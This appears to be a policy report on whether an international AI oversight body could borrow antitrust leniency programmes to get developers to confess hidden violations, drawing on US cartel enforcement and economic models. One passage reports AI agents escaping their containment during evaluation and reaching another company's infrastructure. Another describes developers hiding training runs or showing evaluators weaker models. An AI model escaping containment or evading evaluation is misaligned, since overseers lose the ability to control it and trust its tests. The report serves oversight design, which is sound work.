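# Could an international AI body offer leniency that developers would take, as US antitrust enforcers did with foreign cartels?

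## Why foreign cartel members confessed to US enforcers, and what an international AI body would be

Under a leniency programme, an enforcement authority promises to reduce or waive the punishment of a wrongdoer that reports an offence and helps prove it against the others who took part. The best-known programmes are in antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. From 1993, the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice used its programme to get confessions from companies from Europe and elsewhere that had secretly fixed prices. Canada and the European Union have their own programmes.

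Several governments now want an international body to oversee the development of advanced AI. It would have to uncover conduct that firms hide, in countries where it has no police and perhaps no right of entry. The US record with foreign cartel members looks like a precedent, but how good a precedent it is depends on why they confessed. The Antitrust Division's offer of leniency was backed by the threat of prison terms and very large fines, and an AI body might be able to impose neither. Few writers discuss leniency and AI agreements together, so most of the arguments have to come from work on either cartels or AI agreements.

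### Cartels and the race to confess

A cartel is a secret agreement among competing firms to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. The makers of a vitamin might agree on its price, decide in advance which of them will win a customer's tender, or stay out of each other's territory. US law treats such agreements as felonies, and the people who make them usually know it. *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program* (Hammond, 2004), a speech to fellow enforcers by the Antitrust Division's then director of criminal enforcement, describes cartel members who used code names and prepaid calling cards, hid papers in attics and falsified documents. Investigators have little to go on because members hide the evidence and customers see only the price. But every member knows how the cartel worked, so one confession can reveal more than years of investigation.

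Leniency is a promise of full immunity, or in some systems a reduced penalty, to a wrongdoer that reports the offence and cooperates. The Antitrust Division uses the word only for full immunity. Under its programme, the first company to report pays no criminal fine, and its executives escape prosecution if they also cooperate. No other cartel member qualifies, even one that reports a few hours later, which Hammond said had happened on a number of occasions. Latecomers can still plead guilty and bargain for a smaller fine, but outside the leniency programme. The European Union's programme, as Hammond described it in 2004, also gave the first company full immunity, and it reduced fines by up to half for later companies that helped.

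Waiting to confess is risky because only one company can receive immunity. If every cartel member could have it whenever they asked, each would do best to keep taking the profits and confess only when investigators arrived. Under the one-company limit, each has to worry that another will confess first. Hammond gave the example of a five-member cartel that calls an emergency meeting, and only four members come. The fifth may have missed his plane or may be talking to prosecutors, and the other four cannot tell which. The limit also leaves the enforcer with other members to punish.

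*A Matter of Trust*, a speech Powers gave in early 2020 as a deputy assistant attorney general, explains how a company applies for leniency. Its lawyers can ask for a "marker", which holds its place at the front of the queue, as soon as they find signs of a possible offence. They do not need proof or an admission at that stage. The company then investigates itself, hands over documents from wherever it keeps them in the world, and brings its employees in for interview.

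The first company to confess can fare much better than the second. In the Division's case against sellers of packaged seafood, StarKist was fined $100 million, the statutory maximum. Bumble Bee Foods was fined $25 million, which reflected its inability to pay more. Prosecutors charged four executives of the two companies; three pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the fourth, Bumble Bee's former chief executive. Had either company won leniency, Powers said, it would have paid no criminal fine and prosecutors would not have charged its employees.

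### Hammond's three conditions

Hammond told his audience that getting firms to use a leniency policy is much harder than writing one. He named three conditions that a jurisdiction must meet first. Cartel members that fail to report must face severe sanctions. Firms must believe that the authorities are likely to find out anyway. And they must be able to predict how the authorities will treat them, whether or not they confess.

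Hammond held that prison is the strongest inducement to confess but that a leniency programme can work without it. His example was the European Union, which cannot imprison anyone for price-fixing but made up for this with fines well above American ones relative to the sales the cartel affected. He warned that a jurisdiction that relies on fines alone and cannot reach the European level may attract no applicants, because firms will treat the fine as a cost of doing business. He also warned that, all else being equal, a system that punishes only companies will never draw as many confessions as one that also punishes individuals. An AI body would therefore not strictly need the power to imprison people, but it would need to impose painfully large fines.

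Hammond's own cases suggest that leniency depends on a real risk of detection, so it doesn't replace investigation. Rhône-Poulenc, a French company, won leniency by confessing to its part in the worldwide vitamin cartel, and its help was one of the keys to breaking the cartel. By then the Division had spent more than two years investigating the vitamin industry. It had uncovered agreements in several smaller vitamin markets, and leads from those cases pointed to the huge markets for vitamins A, C and E. Hammond said those leads prompted the confession. The Division went on to find cartels in twelve vitamin markets.

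Investigations often led to others in this way. An inquiry into lysine, an animal-feed additive, led to a cartel in citric acid, which led to one in sodium gluconate, then sodium erythorbate, then maltol. In those five cases, twelve companies and fourteen individuals were convicted, and fines came to more than $250 million. By 2004 the Division was investigating over fifty suspected international cartels, and more than half of those investigations had begun with a lead from an inquiry into another market.

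The Division built this pattern into its offers. Under a policy called Amnesty Plus, a company that was too late to win immunity for one cartel could still win it for a second by reporting that one, and would get a further cut in its fine for the first. A company that knew of a second cartel and kept quiet risked a harsher sentence if the Division discovered it. Hoechst, a German chemicals company, passed up such a chance and later paid a $12 million fine on affected sales of $17 million. Hammond noted that it would have paid no fine if it had reported in time.

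To make leniency predictable, the Division published its policy, a model of the letter it sends successful applicants, and a series of papers on how prosecutors apply the rules. Prosecutors also gave up most of their freedom to refuse applicants. According to Hammond, companies confess in direct proportion to how certain they are of the outcome, and doubt about who qualifies "will kill an amnesty program".

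Powers repeated the same three conditions in 2020, so the Division had held this view for more than fifteen years. But both men were describing and defending their own programme. The conditions also mostly strengthened and weakened together, so it is hard to tell how well a programme would work without one of them.

### The policies of 1978 and 1993

The closest thing to a test is the Division's first leniency policy, adopted in 1978. A company that came forward before an investigation had begun could escape prosecution, but prosecutors kept substantial discretion over whether to grant leniency. According to Hammond, the policy brought in about one application a year and did not lead the Division to detect a single international cartel.

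In 1993 the Division changed three things. Immunity became automatic for a company that met the requirements before any investigation had started. A company could also qualify after an investigation had started, under separate terms. And when a company qualified automatically, so did all the directors, officers and employees who came forward with it and cooperated. Applications then rose nearly twenty-fold, from one a year to about twenty, and Hammond credited the new policy with exposing dozens of large international cartels. Companies had paid more than $2.5 billion in fines for US antitrust crimes since 1997, over 90 per cent of it from investigations in which a leniency applicant had helped.

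Price-fixing was already a crime under the old policy, yet few companies applied for leniency. The threat of punishment was evidently not enough when the promise of leniency was uncertain. It is less clear which of the three changes persuaded companies to apply, because the Division made them all at once. Powers recalled that from the 1990s the Division also steadily added informants, search warrants, secret recordings and later wiretaps, so firms had more reason to fear discovery in the same years that the promise improved. This probably explains some of the twenty-fold rise.

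The two American policies differed in how clear and generous their promises were, but both rested on the criminal law of a state that could enforce it. The Division never tried offering a clear and generous promise without a serious penalty behind it, which is what an AI body might have to do.

### What US enforcers held over foreign firms

A foreign company could have kept silent and trusted to distance. Several things made that a poor bet, and they bore on different people.

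The executives feared prison. In June 2004 Congress raised the maximum sentence for an individual from three years to ten. Eleven executives went to prison in the vitamin cases, six of them foreign nationals. A manager could stay in his own country, but the Division could call on INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and on immigration authorities to track, question and detain him. Some governments would also extradite him. Powers reported that Italy's courts had just ruled in favour of an extradition, making Italy the seventh country in recent years to extradite a defendant in one of the Division's cases, and the second to do so on an antitrust charge alone. Given these small numbers, extradition was probably seldom the main threat. An executive whose work took him to the United States, or through a country willing to hold him for US prosecutors, had more reason to fear being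 arrested while travelling.

Companies faced fines that grew with their sales. A firm that failed to cooperate in time often paid 30 per cent or more of its revenue from the product over the life of the cartel. F. Hoffmann-La Roche, the Swiss drug and vitamin maker, paid $500 million for its part in the vitamin cartel, at that time the largest criminal fine any defendant had paid under any US statute.

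The Division could collect such fines because foreign companies needed to sell in the United States. A company with American customers usually has money, goods or a subsidiary within reach of American courts, and it can escape that reach only by giving up the American market. The Division could therefore prosecute a foreign company without much help from the company's own government. Nine of the twelve companies it prosecuted over vitamins were foreign: three German, three Japanese, two Swiss and one Canadian.

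Cartel members also faced private lawsuits in the United States, where customers can sue for treble damages, or three times their loss. Under the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act, a company with leniency could reduce this to single damages if it met the Act's own cooperation requirement, but it still had to compensate customers for their loss. A confessing firm's remaining exposure is the penalties, lawsuits and retaliation it still faces after receiving leniency. For an international company, these can come from many sources. Powers acknowledged that a growing number of countries allowed damages claims and that defence lawyers saw the cost of reporting to several authorities at once as a reason not to report at all. He proposed closer coordination among enforcers and more uniform law.

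The company also had to worry that one of its own employees would reach the Division first. Under a separate policy for individuals, that employee could obtain immunity alone and leave the company to face prosecution. Even managers who had no part in the offence and no sympathy for the colleague who committed it therefore had reason to report it quickly.

### Cartels that stopped at the border

Hammond gave further evidence that the threat of prison deters cartels. He said the Division had uncovered a significant number of cartels that operated profitably in Europe, Asia and elsewhere but did not extend their agreements to the United States. Their members sold in the American market and had every opportunity to fix prices there, and in some cases it was their largest and potentially most profitable market. According to Hammond, they held back because the executives did not want to risk going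 to jail in America.

This is an enforcer's own testimony. Hammond named none of the cartels and gave no count. He said that cartel members had given this explanation and that his investigators had verified it, but he did not say how. Cartel members talking to US prosecutors have an obvious interest in saying that they left American customers alone. The account also helped his argument that, all else being equal, a system with criminal penalties draws more confessions than one without them. Still, the account is plausible, because cartel members plan what they do and would probably consider where the punishment was worst.

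If the account is right, it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Hammond drew. It concerns deterrence, and a firm deterred from an offence has nothing to confess. It also shows cartel conduct leaving the strict jurisdiction but continuing elsewhere, which was a success for American consumers. But if an AI agreement were meant to prevent a kind of system that would be dangerous wherever it was built, the agreement would fail if a developer moved the forbidden work to a more tolerant country.

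### What an international AI body would do

In this report, an international AI body would be an organisation that states create to monitor compliance with an agreement on AI development. No such body exists, and the proposals for one remain brief. It would monitor developers, the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models. Each developer is based in a home state, whose government can control or shield it.

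The fullest recent statement of what governments want is A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched alongside the UN General Assembly on 21 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the supporters. According to *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, the signatories asked developers to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

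Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. His models were the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, for verification. Others have also compared AI regulation to nuclear regulation, including a candidate for UN chief, as AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported shortly before the leaders met. In another design, jurisdictional certification, the body would certify states rather than firms as meeting AI oversight standards.

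Setting standards, verifying and convening are ways of finding things out or talking about them. According to Biometric Update, a convention would still have to settle whether an international body would also have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

A developer could commit a covert violation of such an agreement, meaning one that it conceals from the body. If the agreement capped the computing power used to train a model, or required notice above a certain level, a developer might run a larger training job without declaring it, or split the job among several data centres so that each part looked permissible. It might leave specialised chips off the inventory it gives inspectors. If the agreement required testing before release, it might show evaluators a weaker version of the model, or omit results that would have delayed the launch.

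Developers may also be tempted to hide serious incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident had an outside victim, and OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. If an escape touched nobody else's computers, the only traces might be in the developer's own logs, and a developer with a duty to report it could be the only one able to.

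Some of these violations need accomplices. A chip supplier, a cloud provider or a second developer in a joint project would know enough to report, and could race the developer to confess much as cartel members race one another. A single firm could commit other violations alone. The American rule that only one firm can win leniency is powerful because a cartel always has at least two members.

### What exists in December 2026

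The United Nations has two bodies that deal with AI in general. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the task of assessing the technology and its effects. Its 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, held its first session in July 2026 and meets again in May 2027. The General Assembly has also called an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, judged in August that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody was discussing a treaty. A treaty has been under discussion since Singapore's proposal in September. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration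 in favour of opening negotiations, which have not begun.

UN members disagree even over modest texts. In November the General Assembly's Second Committee approved Russia's draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI outside the military field. The full Assembly takes it up in December.

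China has gone further than anyone else in setting up an international AI body. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with a Council that takes the decisions and a Secretariat. It has since grown to 38 founding members. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Казаков's report for Russian state television, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The Russian business site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but it gives the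 same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two.

The date matters little to a developer with something to confess, because the functions Magliveras lists for WAICO include no power to inspect or penalise developers. The functions are to match supply and demand among members, build capacity, align strategies and technical standards, support joint research and open-source work, promote global governance of AI, and work with other international organisations. The United States is also not a member, and in November China's ambassador in Washington was still urging it to join (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*).

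Other recent arrangements are voluntary or deal with different matters. On 9 November the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed a common text on AI security. They agreed to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models, and evaluations were to cover malicious use and loss of control. The presidency's communiqué included no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A week later the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers the security of chips, energy and other supplies for AI and sets up working groups, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

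No international body can currently fine a developer, imprison its executives or shut it out of a market. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, have not agreed that one should, and neither joined the September call. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that in the same week President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. At the Security Council that month, the American representative opposed handing responsibility to international organisations, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

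The power to punish developers belongs to national enforcers, the prosecutors and regulators that can act against firms under their own law. These include the European Union's regulators when they apply EU law on AI. California and the European Union already impose binding duties on developers of the most capable models. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He has called on individual countries to hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm and to exclude unsafe companies from their markets.

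A government can act quickly when it chooses to. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days.

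## When a developer would gain by confessing

A developer that has secretly broken an AI agreement can report itself or keep quiet. Hammond's three conditions suggest what would push it to confess, but not how much of each would be enough. Comparing what the developer would lose by confessing with what it would lose by keeping quiet gives a rough answer. The comparison also includes what it would gain by continuing the violation and the chance that somebody else reports it first.

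Suppose a developer stays silent about a violation. Let p be the chance that the international AI body discovers the violation if nobody confesses, and q the chance that a partner in the violation confesses first. The developer escapes only if neither happens, so if the two are independent, its chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If discovered, it suffers a sanction S, which covers fines, damages, lost business and a money value for the executives' risk of prison.

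Confessing also has a price. The developer gives up B, its gain from continuing, which might be a lead over its rivals. It still bears R, the remaining exposure. A developer that would be first to report therefore does better by confessing if:

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)] × S > B + R

A leniency programme directly lowers only R. It may also raise q, because an offer open to every participant gives each of them a reason to betray the others. Other institutions must supply p and S. In the US cartel cases, these were the Antitrust Division's investigators and American criminal law. S can be very large. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the European truck cartel. The paper applies leniency to AI agents that collude, not to developers.

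### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two developers have jointly trained a model above an agreed limit and hidden it. One of them estimates a 15 per cent chance of detection (p = 0.15) and a 20 per cent chance that its partner confesses first (q = 0.20). The sanction would cost it $500 million, continuing is worth $40 million, and it would still face costs of $60 million after receiving leniency.

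The developer's chance of escape is 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, so its chance of discovery is 0.32. The expected penalty for silence is 0.32 × 500, or 160. Confessing costs 40 + 60, or 100, so the developer confesses. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected penalty for silence | Cost of confessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 100 | Confess |
| Sanction of 20 instead of 500 | 6.4 | 100 | Stay silent |
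| No partner (q = 0) | 75 | 100 | Stay silent |
| Home state blocks the penalty half the time | 80 | 100 | Stay silent |
| Remaining exposure of 140 instead of 60 | 160 | 180 | Stay silent |

With the other numbers unchanged, the developer gains by confessing only if the sanction exceeds 312.5. It also stays silent if its home state would block the penalty more than 37.5 per cent of the time, or if its remaining exposure rises above 120. So even a developer facing a sanction of 500 may stay silent, because its government will probably protect it or because lawsuits in other countries would follow a confession.

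The inequality assumes that a silent developer keeps the gain B even if the body later catches it. If discovery wiped out that gain, confessing in the original example would cost 87.2 instead of 100, and none of the choices in the table would change. The inequality also assumes that the developer cares only about average outcomes. A cautious company might accept a higher average cost to replace an uncertain penalty with a certain one. But R can be uncertain too, and a company that cannot predict what will follow its confession may prefer the more familiar risk of staying silent.

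### Why it matters to have a partner

Without a partner, the expected penalty in the example falls by more than half, from 160 to 75. To make up for that, either the sanction would have to rise to about 667 or the chance of detection would have to rise from 15 to just over 20 per cent.

The partner also matters because the same sanctions can produce either lasting silence or a race to confess, depending on how far the two developers trust each other. A fixed q of 20 per cent hides this. If both face the same numbers and trust each other completely, each sets q, the chance of betrayal, at zero. Each then stays silent, because the expected penalty is 75 for silence and 100 for confessing. Once either developer puts q above about 6 per cent, it does better by confessing. Each knows that the other is making the same calculation, so a little suspicion creates more. As q approaches 1, the expected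 penalty for silence approaches 500.

The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo centres his account of leniency on trust. An early version of his paper *Divide et Impera* argues that leniency can deter cartels by making collusion riskier, in a sense defined by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Roughly, the riskier collusion is, the surer each member must be that the others will stick to it before it is safe to take part.

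The enforcer also needs the offense to involve more than one party. Hammond's *Cracking Cartels with Leniency Programs* (2005), a set of slides for competition officials meeting at the OECD in Paris, states that leniency "would make no sense for most other offenses". One of his reasons was that cartels are conspiracies, so there are always other companies or individuals to prosecute after the first one reports. If a firm had acted alone and the enforcer gave it full immunity, there would be nobody left to punish.

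Hammond's objection applies to full immunity, but a reduced penalty may still work for a lone violator. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) restates a 1994 result by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that a lone violator will report itself if the reduced fine is no higher than the full fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the example, a developer that acted alone and had nothing more to gain from the violation would accept any certain loss up to 75. The body could set the developer's total loss from confessing at 75 without weakening deterrence, because the developer would expect to lose the same amount by keeping quiet.

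Motta and Polo point out that a firm needs a bigger discount to confess to a continuing violation, because it also gives up its future profits. With 40 still to gain, the lone developer would confess only if its remaining exposure fell below 35. So a body could in principle draw confessions from developers that acted alone, but it would have to rely entirely on its own chance of catching them. It would also have to keep some penalty for most confessed violations, or developers could break the agreement and then confess to avoid punishment.

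### Which AI violations have a partner

A firm cannot run a cartel by itself, because customers would buy from its rivals. But a developer can commit many AI violations alone, such as undeclared training or hiding a model's escape, and if it wants to get ahead of its rivals, it is very unlikely to tell them. Violations by a single developer are therefore probably the most common kind, and they cannot start a race between firms to confess. The developer's employees would usually know, however, so it would have to consider that one of them might report it first, as a partner might. This could also happen in the American cases.

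Several developers acting together come closest to a cartel. Two companies that share a data centre might agree to leave it off the lists they give inspectors, or tell evaluators the same false story about a weakness in both their models. Each would hold evidence against the other and might gain from the other's punishment, since losing a model or paying a heavy fine would weaken a rival. That gain, which the inequality leaves out, would make confession more attractive. But developers need one another less than price-fixers do, so such cases may be rare.

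Suppliers are a more promising source of confessions because they often have less at stake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cloud provider would lose 10 by giving up one customer, would still face costs of 20 after confessing, and risks a sanction of 250 if it stays silent. With a 15 per cent chance of detection, its expected penalty is 37.5 even if it trusts the developer completely. That is more than the 30 it would lose by confessing, so it confesses. A developer that understands its supplier's position must then expect the supplier to confess, and has reason to report first.

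Leniency for suppliers only works if the agreement makes them liable and they know what they are helping with. A provider that rents out computing power may not know what the customer is training, especially if the developer has split the job. A supplier that depends on one developer for most of its sales may also keep quiet.

The home state can be a partner too, for example if it ordered or paid for the work. It would then have plenty of evidence but little reason to give it to an international body. It may also block the sanction and retaliate against a developer that confesses. So although its involvement adds another party that knows the secret, it can both lower the expected penalty and raise the exposure that remains after confessing.

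### Why a firm would confess later but not at the start

The inequality treats confession as a single decision, but a firm has usually thought about the risk before breaking a rule. The inequality doesn't explain why a firm that expected to be better off confessing would commit the violation in the first place. Motta and Polo's model addresses this by following a cartel over time.

In their model, identical firms decide whether to collude and whether to cooperate if an inquiry begins. The authority opens inquiries at random. If any firm cooperates, the authority convicts the whole cartel immediately. If none does, the authority needs another period to finish the case and may fail to convict. Every firm that cooperates pays the reduced fine, so leniency is not limited to one firm.

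Once an inquiry is open, let p be the authority's chance of proving its case without a confession, S the full fine, R the reduced fine and B the extra profit from one period of collusion. The firms do better by talking if:

[δ ÷ (1 + δ)] × pS − [(1 + δ(1 − p)) ÷ (1 + δ)] × B > R

δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms give to money one period later. The fine counts for less than pS because silent firms pay it later, and at most every second period. The other term is the profit that a firm gives up by talking. If firms are very patient (δ close to 1) and the chance of conviction is even, the condition holds when the reduced fine is less than about a quarter of the full fine minus three-quarters of one period's extra profit. Kaplow and Shavell's simpler rule would compare the reduced fine with half of the full fine, without subtracting any profit.

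In Motta and Polo's model, no firm confesses if leniency is available only before an inquiry opens, because the firms already knew the risk when they chose to collude and nothing has changed since. Opening an inquiry sharply raises the chance of conviction. Motta and Polo therefore attribute much of the success of the 1993 American policy to the rule that let companies qualify after an investigation had begun. Hammond put more weight on predictability, and the model does not show which explanation is right about the real programme. Motta and Polo also mention other ways a firm's position could change. Fines might grow the longer a cartel lasts, the firm might come to think discovery more likely, or more cautious managers might take over.

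Developers would probably behave similarly. One that hid a training run might confess after inspectors ask for its power records, an engineer resigns, or the hidden model's behavior frightens the people who built it. It is unlikely to confess soon after deciding to hide the run just because the body has published a leniency policy. If the body refused leniency once it had begun asking questions, it would lose many of the confessions it could otherwise get.

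Whether leniency helps also depends on the authority's budget. In Motta and Polo's model, an authority with ample resources should deter cartels with full fines and offer no leniency. One with a moderate budget does best to waive the whole fine for firms that cooperate, because it can then open more inquiries with the same staff. An authority with very few resources gains nothing from leniency, since firms do not believe it could prove a case against them. A new AI body with a handful of inspectors might well start with too few resources for leniency to work.

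### Leniency as protection for a traitor

Motta and Polo assume that cartel members agree in advance whether to talk to enforcers. Spagnolo's *Divide et Impera* (2004) focuses on the member that cheats on the cartel. A firm that secretly undercuts its partners is still guilty of having joined the cartel, and its partners may punish it by cutting their own prices or reporting it. Leniency lets the firm undercut them and report the cartel at the same time. The firm then pays no fine, and Spagnolo argues that leniency can also protect it from its partners' punishment. Leniency of this kind works against a cartel even when outsiders are unlikely to detect it.

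Spagnolo also proposes that, beyond granting immunity, the authority reward the first firm to report with money from the fines on the others. In his theory, this can prevent cartels altogether with high but finite fines. Motta and Polo think rewarding firms that have colluded is generally politically unfeasible. An AI body would have a more basic problem with developers acting alone, since there would be no other violator whose fine could fund the reward.

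Chen and Harrington (2005), in *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation*, tested whether leniency still works when the risk of detection and the penalty depend on the prices firms charge. In their numerical analysis, a maximal leniency programme always made collusion harder. Their result, like the others, concerns firms that can betray one another and an authority that can impose penalties.

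### What happened after 1993

Leniency's effectiveness is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. A rise in confessions could mean that the authority is catching a larger share of cartels or that more cartels exist. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this by modelling how the number of discoveries should change over time. If a new policy improves detection, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer cartels to find.

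Miller compared this prediction with all US cartel charges from 1985 to 2005. The pattern was consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence after 1993. This is better evidence than the rise in applications that Hammond cited, but it depends on the model's account of how cartels behave. Neither can separate the effect of the new promise from that of the Division's growing investigative powers, or show how leniency would work without serious penalties.

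Results from Europe were less encouraging. Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its first leniency programme in 1996, according to *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008). That programme was less generous than the American one. According to Motta and Polo, a firm reporting before an inquiry could expect a reduction of 75 to 100 per cent, and one reporting afterwards 50 to 75 per cent at most. The European programme also involved only fines on companies. Either difference might explain the weaker result.

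### Cartels in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because researchers can see every one. Bigoni and colleagues recruited 390 people in Stockholm and Rome and paired them as competing firms. Each player chose a price from 0 to 12. Both players earned 100 points a round if they charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if they charged 9. But a player who charged 7 while the other charged 9 earned 296, leaving the other with 20.

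Two paired players formed a cartel if they agreed to discuss prices. Depending on their group, they faced no antitrust law, fines only, fines with leniency for a player who alone reported the cartel, or fines with a reward for that player. In the last three groups, an unreported cartel had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each round, and if it was, each member was fined 200 points. Members could report secretly before seeing each other's prices, or openly afterwards. Each round, there was a 15 per cent chance that the researchers would reshuffle the pairs.

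| Result | No law | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs outside a cartel that formed one, per round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Average share of pairs in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels that a member reported, per round | Not allowed | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |
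| Average price in cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |

Leniency cut the share of pairs in a cartel by more than half compared with fines alone, because it increased the reward for betrayal. Under leniency, 70 per cent of players who undercut the agreed price also reported in secret, as Spagnolo's theory would predict. With fines only, hardly any did, because the player who reported had to pay the fine too. The threat of outside detection cannot explain the drop in cartels, since the expected loss from it was 20 points a round, while successful collusion brought each player an extra 80. A player who was sure their partner would not betray them therefore had no reason to report.

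Leniency did less for customers. Average prices were about the same as with no law, because the cartels that survived charged more. Part of the gap in cartel prices comes from how the researchers counted. Under leniency, a betrayal usually ended the cartel, so the cartel figures left out the price war that followed. But surviving members also cheated less often than players who faced no law. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that these members had learned what a betrayal led to. Players who cheated after at least one round of successful collusion then earned an average of 119 points a round under leniency, compared with 160 under fines alone.

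If the same result held for an AI agreement, there would be fewer violations, but the partners in those that remained would be steadier and more ambitious, and the agreement might still fail to stop the most dangerous violation.

Rewards almost eliminated trust among cartel members, who reported 118 of 120 cartels in the same round they formed them. Average prices fell well below those in the other groups. Many players seem to have formed cartels only to report their partners and collect the reward.

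According to Bigoni and colleagues, other experiments also show that leniency reduces the number of cartels, but many of their other results differ. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) kept players in the same groups of three throughout and found that leniency lowered prices and made the remaining cartels less stable. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) had groups of three play a single round and found that rewards added no further deterrence.

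A developer would have much more at stake than these players, who earned about €25 each on average, and it would have to guess its chance of detection. The experiments also don't show how a developer acting alone would behave, because every cartel in them had at least two members.

### How leniency can help violators

Leniency makes a violation less risky. Motta and Polo find that, under some conditions, firms that would otherwise have obeyed the law form a cartel because they can pay a reduced fine if an inquiry begins. In the worked example, an expected penalty of 160 would deter a developer from any violation worth less than that. If the developer felt sure it could confess in time, it might expect to lose only its remaining exposure of 60, and a violation worth 100 would become attractive. Motta and Polo conclude that leniency is still worthwhile for an authority that lacks the resources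 to deter cartels outright, because it ends more of the cartels that do form.

That trade may be worse with AI than with cartels. When a cartel collapses, the firms can start competing again. A developer that confesses after training a forbidden model still has the model, and even if it deletes the files, its researchers will remember how they made it. The body could require deletion in return for leniency, but the more it required, the more the developer would lose by confessing.

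Firms may also learn to use leniency repeatedly. *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014) examined European cartel cases and found that 67 firms with more than one offence could apparently exploit the programme to obtain larger fine reductions. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that when an authority links leniency across products, firms may have an incentive to form "sacrificial cartels" in less valuable products and confess to them to reduce the risk of conviction in more valuable ones.

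A developer could try something similar by reporting a few undeclared chips to draw attention away from a hidden training run. Marx and colleagues find that cartel profiling, in which the authority uses what it knows about one cartel to look for others, can reduce the problem. An AI body would need to examine a developer's other work more closely after a confession, and would need enough inspectors to do it.

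## The view that a body without sanctions has nothing to forgive

Leniency is worth only as much to a developer as the penalty it removes. An international AI body that cannot impose penalties would therefore have nothing to offer in return for a confession, however well it designed its programme. On this view, it should expect few confessions or none.

The worked example supports this view. In it, a developer loses 100 by confessing, so one facing a sanction of only 20 would keep quiet even if it were certain of being caught. Better inspection therefore cannot make up for a trivial penalty. Better leniency rules can't either, because they affect who escapes the penalty and how certain that escape is, but not the size of the penalty. Hammond knew of no formula for how heavy fines had to be to attract applicants.

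Discovery can hurt a developer even if nobody fines it, since customers may leave and engineers may resign. *The use of leniency programmes* (2010), a paper by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counts such informal consequences as part of the penalty. But an AI body could forgive only the penalties it controls. A developer whose confession was published would suffer much the same embarrassment as if inspectors had caught it. The body could keep the confession secret, but it would then be hiding a violation from the states that had set it up to find violations.

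### Competition regimes with low penalties

Many countries have copied American and European leniency programmes without adopting equally heavy penalties. Hong Kong's first general competition law took effect in December 2015, with a leniency policy already in place. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of a firm's turnover in Hong Kong for each year of the offence, up to three years. The European Union's ceiling is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. A company with annual sales of $100 million in Hong Kong and $10 billion worldwide would risk at most $30 million in Hong Kong, but up to $1 billion in Europe.

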